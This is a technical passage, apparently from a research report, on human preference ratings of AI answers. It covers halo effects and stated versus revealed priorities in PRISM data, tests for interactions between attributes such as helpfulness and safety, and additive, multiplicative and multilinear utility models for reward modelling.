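In Wang and colleagues' data, helpfulness was almost uncorrelated with verbosity and had a correlation of only 0.18 with complexity, so raters weren't scoring every attribute from a single overall impression. But this is a weak test of the halo effect, because longer or more complex answers aren't necessarily better, so a rater who likes an answer has no reason to score it higher on those attributes. Coherence is a better test, since more of it is always better. Its correlation with helpfulness was 0.63 in the first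 dataset and 0.50 in the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger models they used, which wrote coherently most of the time, so the scores varied less.

A better test is to change one attribute and check whether raters change their judgement of another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted how raters judged errors, making answers seem more factual than they were. Raters also preferred assertive answers and gave too little weight to factual errors in their overall preferences. A weight estimated for rated accuracy would therefore partly reflect how much people value assertiveness. The experiment used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make different mistakes and may sound assertive more consistently, so the size of the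 effect today is uncertain.

### What people say they value and what they reward

PRISM participants first set sliders, from 0 to 100, for how important it was that an AI model be factual, safe, helpful and so on. They held about six conversations each, some on any subject they liked, some on their values and some on a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. After the conversation, they rated the answer they had liked best on seven of the survey's eight attributes and said how much each had mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The importance people had stated at the start was only weakly correlated with these later judgements.

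Chen and colleagues studied this gap in October 2026, using 29,347 answers that 1,396 of the participants had rated. They calculated twelve features from the text of each answer and designed seven of them to match attributes in the survey. For example, they used a count of cautionary phrases for safety and the density of numbers and names for factuality. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length. They then compared answers to the same message, adjusting for which model had written each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

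Ratings rose by 5.56 points per standard deviation of length, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the message, 1.93 for lists and headings, and 1.58 for coherence. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered ratings by 2.14 points, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05). Later in each conversation, when participants compared two answers from the same model, longer answers still got higher ratings, but by only 1.84 points.

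Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. This link was weak (standardised coefficient 0.09), but the link between perceived factuality and the density of numbers and names was close to zero (0.01). Length may have created an impression of knowledge, which would be a halo effect, or the longer answers may have contained more facts that a count of numbers and names would miss.

Chen and colleagues found that people rewarded the attributes they had called important under some measures of those attributes but not others. Besides the seven text measures, they built a composite for each attribute by mixing all twelve features in the proportions that best predicted how people perceived it. They also built a profile of each model from other participants' perceptions of its answers. Table I shows how much an attribute's weight rises, in rating points, when a person's stated importance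 for it is one standard deviation above their own average.

**Table I**

| Attribute | Text measure | Composite | Model profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Creativity | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Fluency | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Factuality | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Range of viewpoints | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
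| Average | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The profiles show that people who cared more about safety gave higher ratings to models that others found safe. This suggests that most of the text measures were poor, which would explain why they showed no apparent link between people's stated priorities and their ratings. But a profile describes a model, not a particular answer, so the 0.85 doesn't show that people recognised the attribute in the answer they were reading.

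The profiles also provide evidence about the halo effect. Across the 21 models, the profiles for different attributes had an average correlation of 0.92, so a model that people rated highly on one attribute usually did well on all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the part that all seven profiles shared, and stated priorities still predicted ratings (an average of 0.29). When they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs when the profiles were the only measure in the statistical model. Raters' perceptions therefore contain some information about specific attributes, at least after averaging over many people.

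People's specific requests were a better predictor of how they weighed length than their general priorities were. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only requests made before the rating. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about this weight.

These results make it harder to interpret raters' explanations of their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a language model search such explanations for 24 further factors, including politeness and empathy. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned style, which the researchers took as a sign that their guidelines had kept raters focused on substance. But in PRISM, people's reasons for choosing an answer closely matched how they perceived it (0.55) and had almost no relation to its length (0.045). A rater who likes a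 longer answer may sincerely call it more informative and never mention length.

Stated priorities also did not help predict which answers a person would prefer. A model based on the average rater ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The most useful information about individuals that Chen and colleagues tried was each person's written requests, which added 0.13 percentage points. A better model of the average rater added 1.11 points. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, but six conversations were far too few to measure this for one person.

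The weights also changed with the conversation. Compared with unguided conversations, controversial ones raised the weight on length by 1.68 points, shrank the penalty for refusal wording by 1.18, and lowered the weight on relevance by 1.43. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* found a similar pattern for reasoning and nuance in the same dataset. By its coefficients, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability that an answer showed both increased its odds of getting the top rating by about 8% in unguided conversations and 16% in controversial ones. (The paper gives 12% and 33%, but it takes a tenth of the effect of a 100-point rise, and odds compound.)

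These interactions are between an attribute and the request. Chen and colleagues didn't directly estimate interactions between two attributes of the same answer. A more flexible model, which can represent such interactions, ordered pairs correctly 0.76 percentage points more often than a linear model with the same inputs. But it can also represent diminishing returns to length, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that attributes interact.

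### When safety matters only if it is missing

The link between length and ratings in PRISM may be partly due to other differences between the answers. The answers were also unusually short. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing ratings, and 12.9% of the answers in the reanalysis broke off mid-sentence. An extra sentence can complete a 50-word answer but may only pad a 500-word one. In Wang and colleagues' data, where answers were much longer, the correlation between length and helpfulness was only 0.08.

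The near-zero weight on cautionary phrases is also an average. If such phrases raised the rating by 5 points in the 10% of conversations where the request carried some risk, and lowered it by half a point in the rest, the average effect would be 0.05 points. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in this weight between the three types of conversation, but these types don't separate risky requests from harmless ones.

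Safety may also matter only when it is missing. Suppose a rater takes 50 points off a dangerous answer but gives no credit for extra caution in a safe one. If almost all the answers are safe, this rater's scores will look like those of someone who doesn't care about safety. The reanalysis doesn't test this, but some of PRISM's figures fit it. The answers people liked best averaged 85.1 out of 100 on safety, higher than on any other attribute. Yet people rated the importance of safety to their choice at only 72.1 on average, and this 13-point gap was the largest for any attribute. Kirk and colleagues also found that safety was the only attribute for which the two ratings weren't strongly correlated. We would expect all this if people usually had several safe answers to choose from.

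PRISM can't confirm the explanation, because participants rated the attributes of only their favourite answer. If they rejected another answer because it was dangerous, the attribute ratings don't show that. To test the explanation, a study would have to deliberately include unsafe answers and collect attribute ratings for all of them.

### Whether to split annotation by attribute

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues for splitting annotation on other grounds. He writes that developers rarely make clear what raters' judgements are for. Raters might be extending the developers' own preferences to new cases, providing evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Different attributes call for different roles. Whether a dose of medicine is correct is a factual matter, so developers should ask people with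 medical knowledge. Whether an answer is offensive depends on community standards, which a representative sample can reveal. The tone of an answer may be the developer's own choice, and whether a model should take sides in a political controversy may be for the public to decide.

Each role requires different raters, instructions and checks. Agreement between raters is a good check when they measure doses, but not when they serve as a representative sample, because their disagreement is then part of what developers want to measure. Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of the process, for example if developers recruit raters to represent the public and then remove the ones they disagree with. Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into "separable dimensions", each with its own process. He considers even helpfulness and harmlessness too broad to be single dimensions.

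Coyne uses "separable" to mean that different people can judge the attributes in different ways, which doesn't require utility to be a sum. He leaves open how to weigh the attributes when they conflict, but points out that a single overall score already contains weights that nobody has stated. He adds that developers can ask whether the weights should come from their own preferences, from evidence or from the public.

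That reply works less well if attributes interact, because then no fixed weights are right. Splitting the work could also make an interaction harder to notice. If pharmacists judge only accuracy and members of the public judge only tone, nobody judges whether a reassuring tone makes a wrong answer worse, so some raters would still have to compare whole answers.

Separate judgements also take more work to collect. Coyne cites a study in which they worked better than overall ones, but Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, found the opposite. They trained reward models on about 5,000 AI-generated images, each of which nine people had rated for overall satisfaction. One model learned directly from the overall ratings. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and then combined those predictions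 in a weighted sum. The first model predicted people's ratings of new images better, and needed only one judgement per image from each rater.

The result is limited because a language-and-image model scored the attributes and may have scored them differently than people would. The weighted sum also could not account for interactions between attributes. When new raters compared the images that the two approaches ranked highest, they chose each approach's image about a quarter of the time and were unsure the other half.

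These raters also struggled with some individual attributes. They were unsure 31% of the time about which image was more distorted, 83% of the time about which was more disturbing, and 99% of the time about which was funnier. Judging all eight image-quality attributes took about 186 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for one overall judgement.

In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues set the overall score themselves, using a rule based on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. Reward models that learned these three attributes did better than one that learned only the overall score. Adding other attributes helped little, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers left out the three in the rule. Developers don't have such a rule for people's preferences, so they first have to find out which attributes matter.

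## Detecting interactions and the cost of ignoring them

Researchers need a person's judgements of whole answers to find out whether the value they place on extra helpfulness depends on how safe the answer is. Ratings of helpfulness and safety wouldn't show this, even if they were perfect. The available tests differ in how much they assume about people's choices, and a negative result means something different in each.

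### Looking for a reversal

The test with the weakest assumptions is whether a rater's preference reverses. The rater compares a helpful answer with an unhelpful one twice, once when both are harmful and once when both are safe. The person in Table B would prefer the unhelpful answer in the first pair and the helpful one in the second. No sum of separate values for helpfulness and safety can represent those preferences, whatever scale is used.

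Real raters are inconsistent, so one pair of choices proves little. If a rater picks the vague harmful answer over the detailed one 65% of the time, a study needs about 85 such choices to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the rater is choosing at random. Few people would judge the same two answers that often, so the choices have to come from many questions or many people.

Results from many people can still reveal individual reversals. Suppose everyone judges both pairs, 60% choose the unhelpful answer when both answers are harmful, and 90% choose the helpful one when both are safe. At least half of the people must have reversed their preference. But if only 30% reverse and the rest always choose the helpful answer, the majority chooses the helpful answer in both pairs, and a researcher who looks only at majorities will miss the reversals.

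Attributes can interact even when there is no reversal. The person in Table A never reverses, but values helpfulness six times as much in a safe answer as in a harmful one.

### Randomization tests

A randomization test needs an experiment in which the researcher knows how each attribute was assigned, but it doesn't need a model of how people choose. In *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, Ham, Imai and Janson use one to ask whether an attribute affects choices in any way. They calculate a statistic that grows with the attribute's apparent influence. Then they redraw the attribute at random for every profile, following the study's own rules, and calculate the statistic again with the choices and the other attributes unchanged. If the attribute has no effect, the real data should look like one more redraw. When *b* of *B* redraws give a statistic at least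 as large as the real one, the p-value is:

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The p-value is valid whichever statistic the researcher picks, but a badly chosen statistic will miss real effects. Ham, Imai and Janson compute theirs from a logistic regression that includes every pairwise interaction and shrinks weak terms towards zero. In simulations with 3,000 choices, their test detected an effect about 20 percentage points more often than a test of the AMCE when interactions made up roughly 30% of the variance that the attributes explained. When there were no interactions, it detected the effect about 3 points less often.

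They also reanalysed a study in which 1,396 Americans each compared five pairs of imaginary immigrants. The average effect of coming from Mexico instead of Europe was not significant (p = 0.27), but the randomization test gave p = 0.042 with interaction terms in its statistic and p = 0.082 without them. This suggests that including interactions helped the test detect an effect, though 0.042 and 0.082 are not very different amounts of evidence.

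Their second example, on the gender of candidates for Congress, is less secure. The p-value was about 0.9 for the average effect and about 0.03 for the randomization test. But the researchers had used separate data on presidential candidates to pick out one interaction, between gender and party, and gave it extra prominence in the test statistic. When they instead used the second-ranked interaction, between gender and the candidate's position on abortion, the p-value was 0.078.

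A significant result doesn't establish an interaction, because the test's null hypothesis is that the attribute has no effect of any kind. Someone who always values helpfulness at 40 points would also produce a significant result. An interaction is a plausible explanation when the test is significant but the average effect is close to zero, as it would be for the person in Table B. Even then, the result could occur because some people like the attribute and others dislike it.

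The same test could detect interactions if the two answers in each pair differed in helpfulness but shared one level of safety, which the researcher assigns at random. If the values of helpfulness and safety add, the shared level shouldn't affect which answer people choose. The researcher can then redraw the shared levels at random and check whether choices depend on safety more strongly in the real data than in the redrawn data. A significant result would mean that safety changes the choice between more and less help. But unless the preference also reverses at some level of safety, the change might only reflect people choosing less carefully.

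A null result from a randomization test doesn't rule out an effect, because the test may have used too little data or a statistic that can't detect that effect. For example, the regression that Ham, Imai and Janson use sets an interaction to zero if neither attribute has an effect on average, so it would miss two attributes that matter only in combination. The test also can't be used on ordinary feedback data, where nobody assigned the attributes at random.

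### Interaction terms in a logit model

Feedback data of that kind leave researchers with a statistical model of the choices. A logit model needs stronger assumptions than a randomization test, but it also estimates how large an interaction is. Let *h* be 1 for a helpful answer and 0 otherwise, and *s* be 1 for a safe answer and 0 otherwise. If Δ means the difference between the two answers in a pair, the model is:

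$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_h\,\Delta h+\beta_s\,\Delta s+\gamma\,\Delta(hs)$$

*P* is the chance that a person chooses the first answer. The product *hs* is 1 only for an answer that is both helpful and safe, so *γ* is the interaction on the log-odds scale. Setting *γ* to 0 gives the additive model.

Adding a term always lets a model fit the same data at least as well, so a fair test uses choices that the model hasn't seen. The researcher fits the model with *γ* to half the choices and calculates how probable it makes the other half. They then divide by the highest probability that any additive model can give to that other half:

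$$R=\frac{L_{\text{interaction}}(\text{held-out choices})}{\max L_{\text{additive}}(\text{held-out choices})}$$

*R* is never negative, and if an additive model is true, it averages at most 1. In that case, it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, so an *R* of 20 is significant at the usual 5% level. That guarantee covers a single look at the data. Molitor and colleagues use a stronger result, Ville's inequality, to let researchers check their results as often as they like. It limits the chance that a suitably built running measure ever reaches 20.

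The number of choices this takes depends on which pairs people see. Suppose they pick the more helpful answer 73% of the time when both answers are safe and 35% of the time when both are harmful. An additive model has to predict the same percentage for both kinds of pair. If half the pairs are harmful, *R* should reach 20 after about 40 held-out choices. If only 2% are harmful, it takes about 490, because the 480 or so safe pairs barely change *R*.

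Researchers more often fit both models to all the data and use a standard significance test. This test can give far too many false positives when there are many interaction terms. Ham, Imai and Janson simulated 5,000 choices that no attribute affected and fitted a logit model with every pairwise interaction. With six attributes of four levels each, the test for one attribute gave a false positive 7% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With thirteen attributes, the rate was 34%. The thirteen-attribute model has 742 coefficients, so there are fewer than seven choices per coefficient.

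If the test doesn't detect an interaction, the interaction may be small on the log-odds scale, or the data may contain too few of the pairs that would reveal it. The interaction in people's utilities could still be large, because log-odds measure how consistently people choose.

### False alarms

A curved response scale can create an interaction that isn't in a person's values. Suppose someone values helpfulness at 36 points and safety at 64, and an answer's utility is the sum. They are reluctant to use the top of the rating scale, so their rating is ten times the square root of the utility. They rate the unhelpful, harmful answer 0, the helpful, harmful one 60, the unhelpful, safe one 80 and the helpful, safe one 100. Helpfulness seems to add 60 points to the rating of a harmful answer and only 20 to that of a safe one.

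This is a removable interaction, so with only two attributes at two levels each, the researcher can't tell whether the curve or the person's values caused it. More attributes can help because the same curve applies to the whole answer. If the curve flattens towards the top, it makes every pair of desirable attributes look like substitutes. A mixture of substitutes and complements would need another explanation, or a curve that bends both ways. The researcher can also fit a model that adds up the attribute values and applies a flexible curve to the total, then include interaction terms only if they improve its predictions.

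Pooling people who weight attributes differently can also make the attributes appear to interact when they don't. Suppose half of a study's raters care only about helpfulness and half care only about safety, and the attribute a rater cares about adds 4 to that rater's Bradley-Terry score for an answer. No rater's scores contain an interaction. Table J shows how often each answer would beat a fixed baseline, another unhelpful, harmful answer.

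**Table J**

| Answer | Win rate, helpfulness group | Win rate, safety group | Pooled win rate | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, harmful | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Helpful, harmful | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Unhelpful, safe | 50% | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Helpful, safe | 98% | 98% | 98% | 4.00 |

In the pooled log-odds, helpfulness adds 1.05 to a harmful answer and 2.95 to a safe one, an interaction of 1.90. This interaction arises because averaging percentages and then taking log-odds gives a different result from averaging log-odds. If the baseline is a helpful, safe answer, the interaction for the same people is −1.90, so the attributes look like substitutes rather than complements even though nobody's preferences have changed.

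Evaluations that compare every answer with a fixed baseline are therefore especially prone to this error. Comparing answers that differ in only one attribute avoids it. In this example, people choose the more helpful answer 74% of the time whether both answers are harmful or both are safe. Using all six pairs of the four answers equally often also works, because the positive and negative errors cancel. Researchers who have many choices from each person can estimate separate weights for each and check whether the interaction disappears.

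Pooling can also hide a disagreement. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that an ordinary reward model gives too little influence to people with strong preferences, because their choices are already predictable. In a version of its example, 70% of people prefer an answer to the alternative by 1 unit on the log-odds scale, and 30% prefer the alternative by 10. The average preference for the answer is −2.3, but people choose it 51% of the time, so its pooled score is positive. Suppose this answer is the more detailed of two harmful ones, and everyone likes detail in safe answers. Then the average preference for detail is positive in safe answers and negative in harmful ones, but the pooled scores for detail are positive in both cases.

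Aouad and colleagues propose training on whether the model predicts each choice correctly, regardless of its confidence. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. In simulations with language models in place of real users, it reduced disagreement with the average preference from 12% of comparisons to 8%. But the utilities in the 70%/30% example aren't symmetric, so this method would produce the majority's ranking there too.

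### Weights that vary with the request

People may value an attribute differently depending on what they asked. For example, Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more in controversial conversations. This finding doesn't show that the value of length depends on any other attribute of the answer.

When harmful answers cluster in certain kinds of question, it is easy to confuse an interaction between attributes with a difference between kinds of question. Suppose helpfulness is worth 50 points on ordinary questions and 10 on medical ones, whether or not the answer is safe. A dataset has 100 answers to each kind of question. All the ordinary answers are safe, but 80 of the medical ones are harmful. Helpfulness is then worth an average of 43 points among the safe answers and 10 among the harmful ones. This 33-point difference looks like an interaction between helpfulness and safety,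 even though safety doesn't change the value of helpfulness on any question.

To separate the two explanations, a study needs all four combinations of helpfulness and safety for the same question. If the values add within each question, developers can keep an additive model and let its weights depend on the request. That wouldn't be enough for the person in Table B, whose preference reverses between two pairs of answers to the same question.

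### What a sum gets wrong in Table B

Table K shows the additive model that comes closest to the utilities in Table B when all four answers count equally. In this model, helpfulness is worth 15 points, the average of its −20 in a harmful answer and its 50 in a safe one. Safety is worth 65 points.

**Table K**

| Answer | Actual utility | Additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, harmful | 20 | 2.5 | −17.5 |
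| Helpful, harmful | 0 | 17.5 | +17.5 |
| Unhelpful, safe | 50 | 67.5 | +17.5 |
| Helpful, safe | 100 | 82.5 | −17.5 |

This model is good by the usual measures, because it explains 78% of the variance in utility and ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly. It misranks the remaining pair, which compares a more helpful harmful answer with a less helpful one.

When harmful answers are rare, an additive model ranks more pairs correctly but overstates the value of helpfulness in harmful answers by more. Suppose one answer in ten is harmful, and half of both the safe and the harmful answers are helpful. If we draw two answers at random and ignore pairs in which both answers are of the same kind, an additive model ranks over 99% of the remaining pairs correctly. But its estimate for helpfulness is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 50 = 43 points, even in a harmful answer, which is almost three times the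 estimate in Table K.

The mistake can show up when a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose it writes four. If at least one is safe, the additive model will pick a safe one, which is what the person wants. But if the system has misunderstood the danger, all four may be harmful. When each is as likely to be detailed as vague, the additive model picks a detailed one unless all four are vague, which means 94% of the time. A model with the correct utilities would pick a detailed one only if all four were detailed, which happens 6% of the time. Writing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is safe, but if none is, the additive model is even more likely to pick a detailed one.

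The additive model also misjudges when the AI should risk a full answer about the medicines instead of declining. The AI should attempt one when its chance of recognising the danger is above 50%, according to the utilities in Table B, but the additive model's predictions in Table K raise that threshold to 77%. An AI that followed the additive model would therefore be too reluctant to answer, and would also give too much detail when its answer was wrong.

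For Table A, the closest additive model ranks all six pairs correctly, so it can be used to select the best answer. However, it raises the threshold for attempting an answer from 33% to 46%.

Reward models in use make many more mistakes than these imaginary ones, and their average accuracy is little help in identifying which mistakes they make. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examines a small open reward model trained partly on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had released. The model agreed with the human choice in 74% of 160,800 pairs. Training on those comparisons had corrected many of its earlier mistakes, but it now got 8% of the pairs wrong that it had previously got right.

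A language model that labelled the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after this training, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Revel and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy human choices, which is plausible because two separately trained models disagreed with the human choices in similar ways.

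They also estimated how much each of 19 features contributed to the reward model's score. A harmless text scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one whose other features were the same. The regression has no interaction terms, so this figure is an average across helpful and unhelpful texts. Adding the product of helpfulness and harmlessness to the regression would test whether the reward model scores a detailed harmful answer lower than a vague harmful one.

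### The case for adding anyway

Simple sums have predicted outcomes well in another field. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares them with human judges in predicting outcomes such as psychiatric diagnoses and university grades. Table L gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the real outcome. The "model of the judges" is a weighted sum fitted to the judges' predictions, and "equal weights" is a sum that gives every standardised variable the same weight.

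**Table L**

| What they predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

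Models with equal weights predicted more accurately than the judges every time. Even a model fitted to the judges' own predictions was more accurate than they were. Dawes argues that this is because a sum keeps a judge's general policy but removes their inconsistency. Raters of AI answers are inconsistent too, so an additive model may represent what they value better than their individual choices do.

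The last row is the most relevant to interactions. An experiment by Yntema and Torgerson gave each ellipse a value that depended on its size, eccentricity and greyness (*i*, *j* and *k*) only through products:

$$\text{value}=ij+jk+ik$$

A sum with equal weights still had a correlation of 0.97 with this value. To see how, write each variable as its average *m* plus a deviation, and multiply out the products. Most of the variation then comes from terms with a single deviation, which a sum can represent. If the three variables are independent and have the same average and the same variance *v*, the share of variance that a sum explains is:

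$$\frac{4m^2}{4m^2+v}$$

If each variable takes the whole numbers from 1 to 6 equally often, a sum explains 94% of the variance in the value, which is a correlation of 0.97. If each runs from −3 to 3 instead, *m* is zero and a sum explains none of the variance. The formula for the value is the same in both cases, but increasing a variable always raises the value when all the variables are positive and can lower it when some are negative.

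Dawes states that linear models work when each variable can be scaled so that more of it predicts a better outcome, whatever the values of the other variables. For the tables, this means that each attribute has to be preferentially independent of the others. Table A meets this condition, but Table B does not.

His argument that the exact weights hardly matter has the same limit. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally variable, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, but this kind of agreement depends on the weights keeping their signs. He describes how the Denver police chose a new bullet by giving equal weight to stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weighting would have chosen one of the eight. In Table B, that safeguard works against the person because the detailed harmful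 answer is more helpful than the vague one and no less safe by its label, so it scores higher under every set of positive weights.

The correlations in the first four rows are also weak evidence that interactions are unimportant. Even the best possible weights explain only 21% to 48% of the variance in those outcomes. The sums did well compared with human judges, but the rest of the variance could come from chance, missing variables or interactions. Market researchers often defend additive conjoint models by arguing that separate attribute effects explain most of the variation in preferences, but such effects also explain 78% of the variance in Table B.

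Additive models are easier to justify when data are scarce. Dawes reports that a regression needs 15 to 20 observations per variable before its weights predict better than equal ones. By that rough guide, estimating the 20 part-worths for the five HelpSteer2 attributes would take 300 to 400 observations, and adding the 160 interactions between pairs of attributes would raise the total to between 2,700 and 3,600. A researcher with 500 choices would probably do better to leave out most of the interactions and test the one or two that could change which answer people prefer.

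### Experiments with real answers

The most direct evidence would come from factorial experiments, which vary two attributes of real AI answers independently. One experiment could vary accuracy and confidence to test whether people value a confident tone less when the answer is wrong. Another could vary whether the AI refuses and how polite it is.

In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) used a design that could show such interactions. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite its answers to three questions at three levels of each of nine styles, including friendliness, complexity and authoritativeness, which makes 59,049 possible answers across the three questions. Ten people in the UK adjusted one style at a time, with the other eight fixed, and picked the version they liked best. Repeating this at different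 settings of the other styles is almost exactly a test for reversals.

The researchers instead analysed whether the effect of each style depended on the user's personality or trust in language models. They report several such effects, including that more authoritative answers appealed more to agreeable people and less to neurotic ones. These results are shaky because only 162 choices remained after filtering, and the regression has no term for repeated choices by the same person. With ten participants, one unusual person could produce an apparent effect of personality. Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary.

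People do seem to differ in how much accuracy they would give up. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked 173 Americans whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it is humanlike, despite incorrect or misleading information. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.52 among people who used both every day and 2.72 among those who used only Google daily. The question measured agreement rather than choices between answers, but if the difference carries over to choices, pooling the two groups could produce the false alarm in Table J.

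Neither study tests whether the value of one attribute depends on another attribute of the same answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's experiment on assertiveness came closest, and showed that a confident tone changed how many errors raters noticed. To separate how much participants value accuracy from how well they notice errors, researchers studying accuracy and confidence would therefore have to tell some of them which answers were wrong.

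Such an experiment doesn't need many choices if the interaction is large. Suppose people choose the more confident of two accurate answers 70% of the time, and the more confident of two inaccurate ones 55% of the time. About 160 independent choices between accurate answers and 160 between inaccurate ones would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second figure were 62.5%, the difference would be half as large, and the same chance of detecting it would require about 620 of each.

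## Utility models that include interactions

When helpfulness is worth more in a safe answer than in a harmful one, a sum of attribute utilities assigns the wrong utility to some answers. Several formulas can include interactions without requiring the researcher to value every answer directly. They differ in which interactions they allow and how many questions the researcher must ask.

### The multiplicative form

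Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form adds a single number to the additive model. As Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, explains, it requires every group of attributes, and not just every single one, to be utility independent of the rest. Utility is then either a sum or:

$$1+K\,u(\mathbf{x})=\prod_i\,[\,1+K\lambda_i\,v_i(x_i)\,]$$

Here utility runs from 0 to 1, *v* is an attribute's local value, *λ* is its scaling constant with the worst answer as the reference, and *K* is the interaction constant.

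On this scale, Table A gives helpfulness a constant of 0.1 and safety a constant of 0.4. The best answer has utility 1 and local values of 1, so:

$$1+K=(1+0.1K)(1+0.4K)$$

The solution other than zero is *K* = 12.5. Multiplying out the general formula gives:

$$u=0.1\,v_h+0.4\,v_s+0.5\,v_h v_s$$

The 50-point interaction is the 0.5, which equals 12.5 × 0.1 × 0.4. *K* alone doesn't measure the interaction, because someone with constants of 0.25 and 0.25 would have the same interaction of 0.5 but a *K* of 8.

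If the constants add up to less than 1, *K* is positive and the attributes are complements. If they add up to more than 1, *K* lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes. If they add up to exactly 1, utility is a sum.

This form needs no more questions than the additive one. The anchor procedure already measures the constants for all five of Wang and colleagues' attributes, and the researcher can calculate *K* from the difference between the constants' sum and 1. But anything besides interaction that shifts the constants also changes *K*. The cautious person with constants of 50 and 70 would get a *K* of −0.57 and seem to treat helpfulness and safety as substitutes, even though that person's utilities for the two attributes add.

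The formula also uses one number to describe every interaction. If all the scaling constants are positive, the attributes are all complements or all substitutes, so helpfulness and safety can't be complements while a warning and a referral are substitutes. The scaling constants also fix the relative sizes of the interactions. If the constants are 0.1 for helpfulness, 0.4 for safety and 0.1 for brevity, the interaction between helpfulness and brevity has to be a quarter of the one between helpfulness and safety.

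Averages for single attributes can mislead under this form. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) points out that one plan can beat another on every attribute and still be worse overall. Suppose one AI system gives the helpful, safe answer half the time and the unhelpful, harmful one the other half. A second system gives the helpful, safe answer 10% of the time, the helpful, harmful one 45% and the refusal 45%. The second system is both helpful and safe more often than the first (55% against 50% on each attribute). But the person in Table A values its answers at 32.5 on average, compared with 50 for the first system.

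### The multilinear form

The multilinear form gives every set of attributes its own constant, so some pairs can be complements and others substitutes. It requires only that each attribute be utility independent of all the others together, which is a weaker condition than the multiplicative form needs. However, it takes more questions to fit. Five attributes have 32 combinations of best and worst levels, and 30 of them need a gamble on a whole answer. With the 15 local gambles, that makes 45 questions, compared with 20 for the multiplicative form.

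Table B also fits a formula of this shape. Let *h* be 1 for a helpful answer and *s* be 1 for a safe one, with 0 otherwise:

$$u=0.2-0.2h+0.3s+0.7hs$$

The formula starts at 0.2 because the unhelpful, harmful answer isn't the worst one for this person. Helpfulness lowers the utility of a harmful answer by 0.2 and raises the utility of a safe one by 0.5.

Four coefficients can reproduce any four utilities, even those in Table B, which violate utility independence, so the good fit is no evidence that the model's form is right. To test the form, a study needs at least one attribute with three levels.

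*GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2004) gives an example with three main courses and two wines. With red wine, a diner prefers lamb to vegetables and vegetables to beef. With white wine, the diner likes lamb and vegetables equally and still puts beef last. No multilinear utility fits these preferences, because the white-wine utilities would have to be a stretched and shifted copy of the red-wine ones. Lamb and vegetables would then be equal with white wine only if they were also equal with red.

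Raters of AI answers could easily have preferences of this kind. Suppose the person in Table B thinks that partial instructions for taking the two medicines are as dangerous as full ones, and so gives both a utility of 0. Under the multilinear form, "partly helpful" and "helpful" would then have to be equally good in safe answers too. If the person gives a partly helpful, safe answer 70 and a helpful, safe one 100, the form cannot represent their preferences.

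Sometimes only one attribute is utility independent. Abbas proves a general expansion theorem that covers this case. If helpfulness is utility independent of safety, but not the reverse, then:

$$u(x,y)=[1-v(x)]\,u(x_0,y)+v(x)\,u(x^*,y)$$

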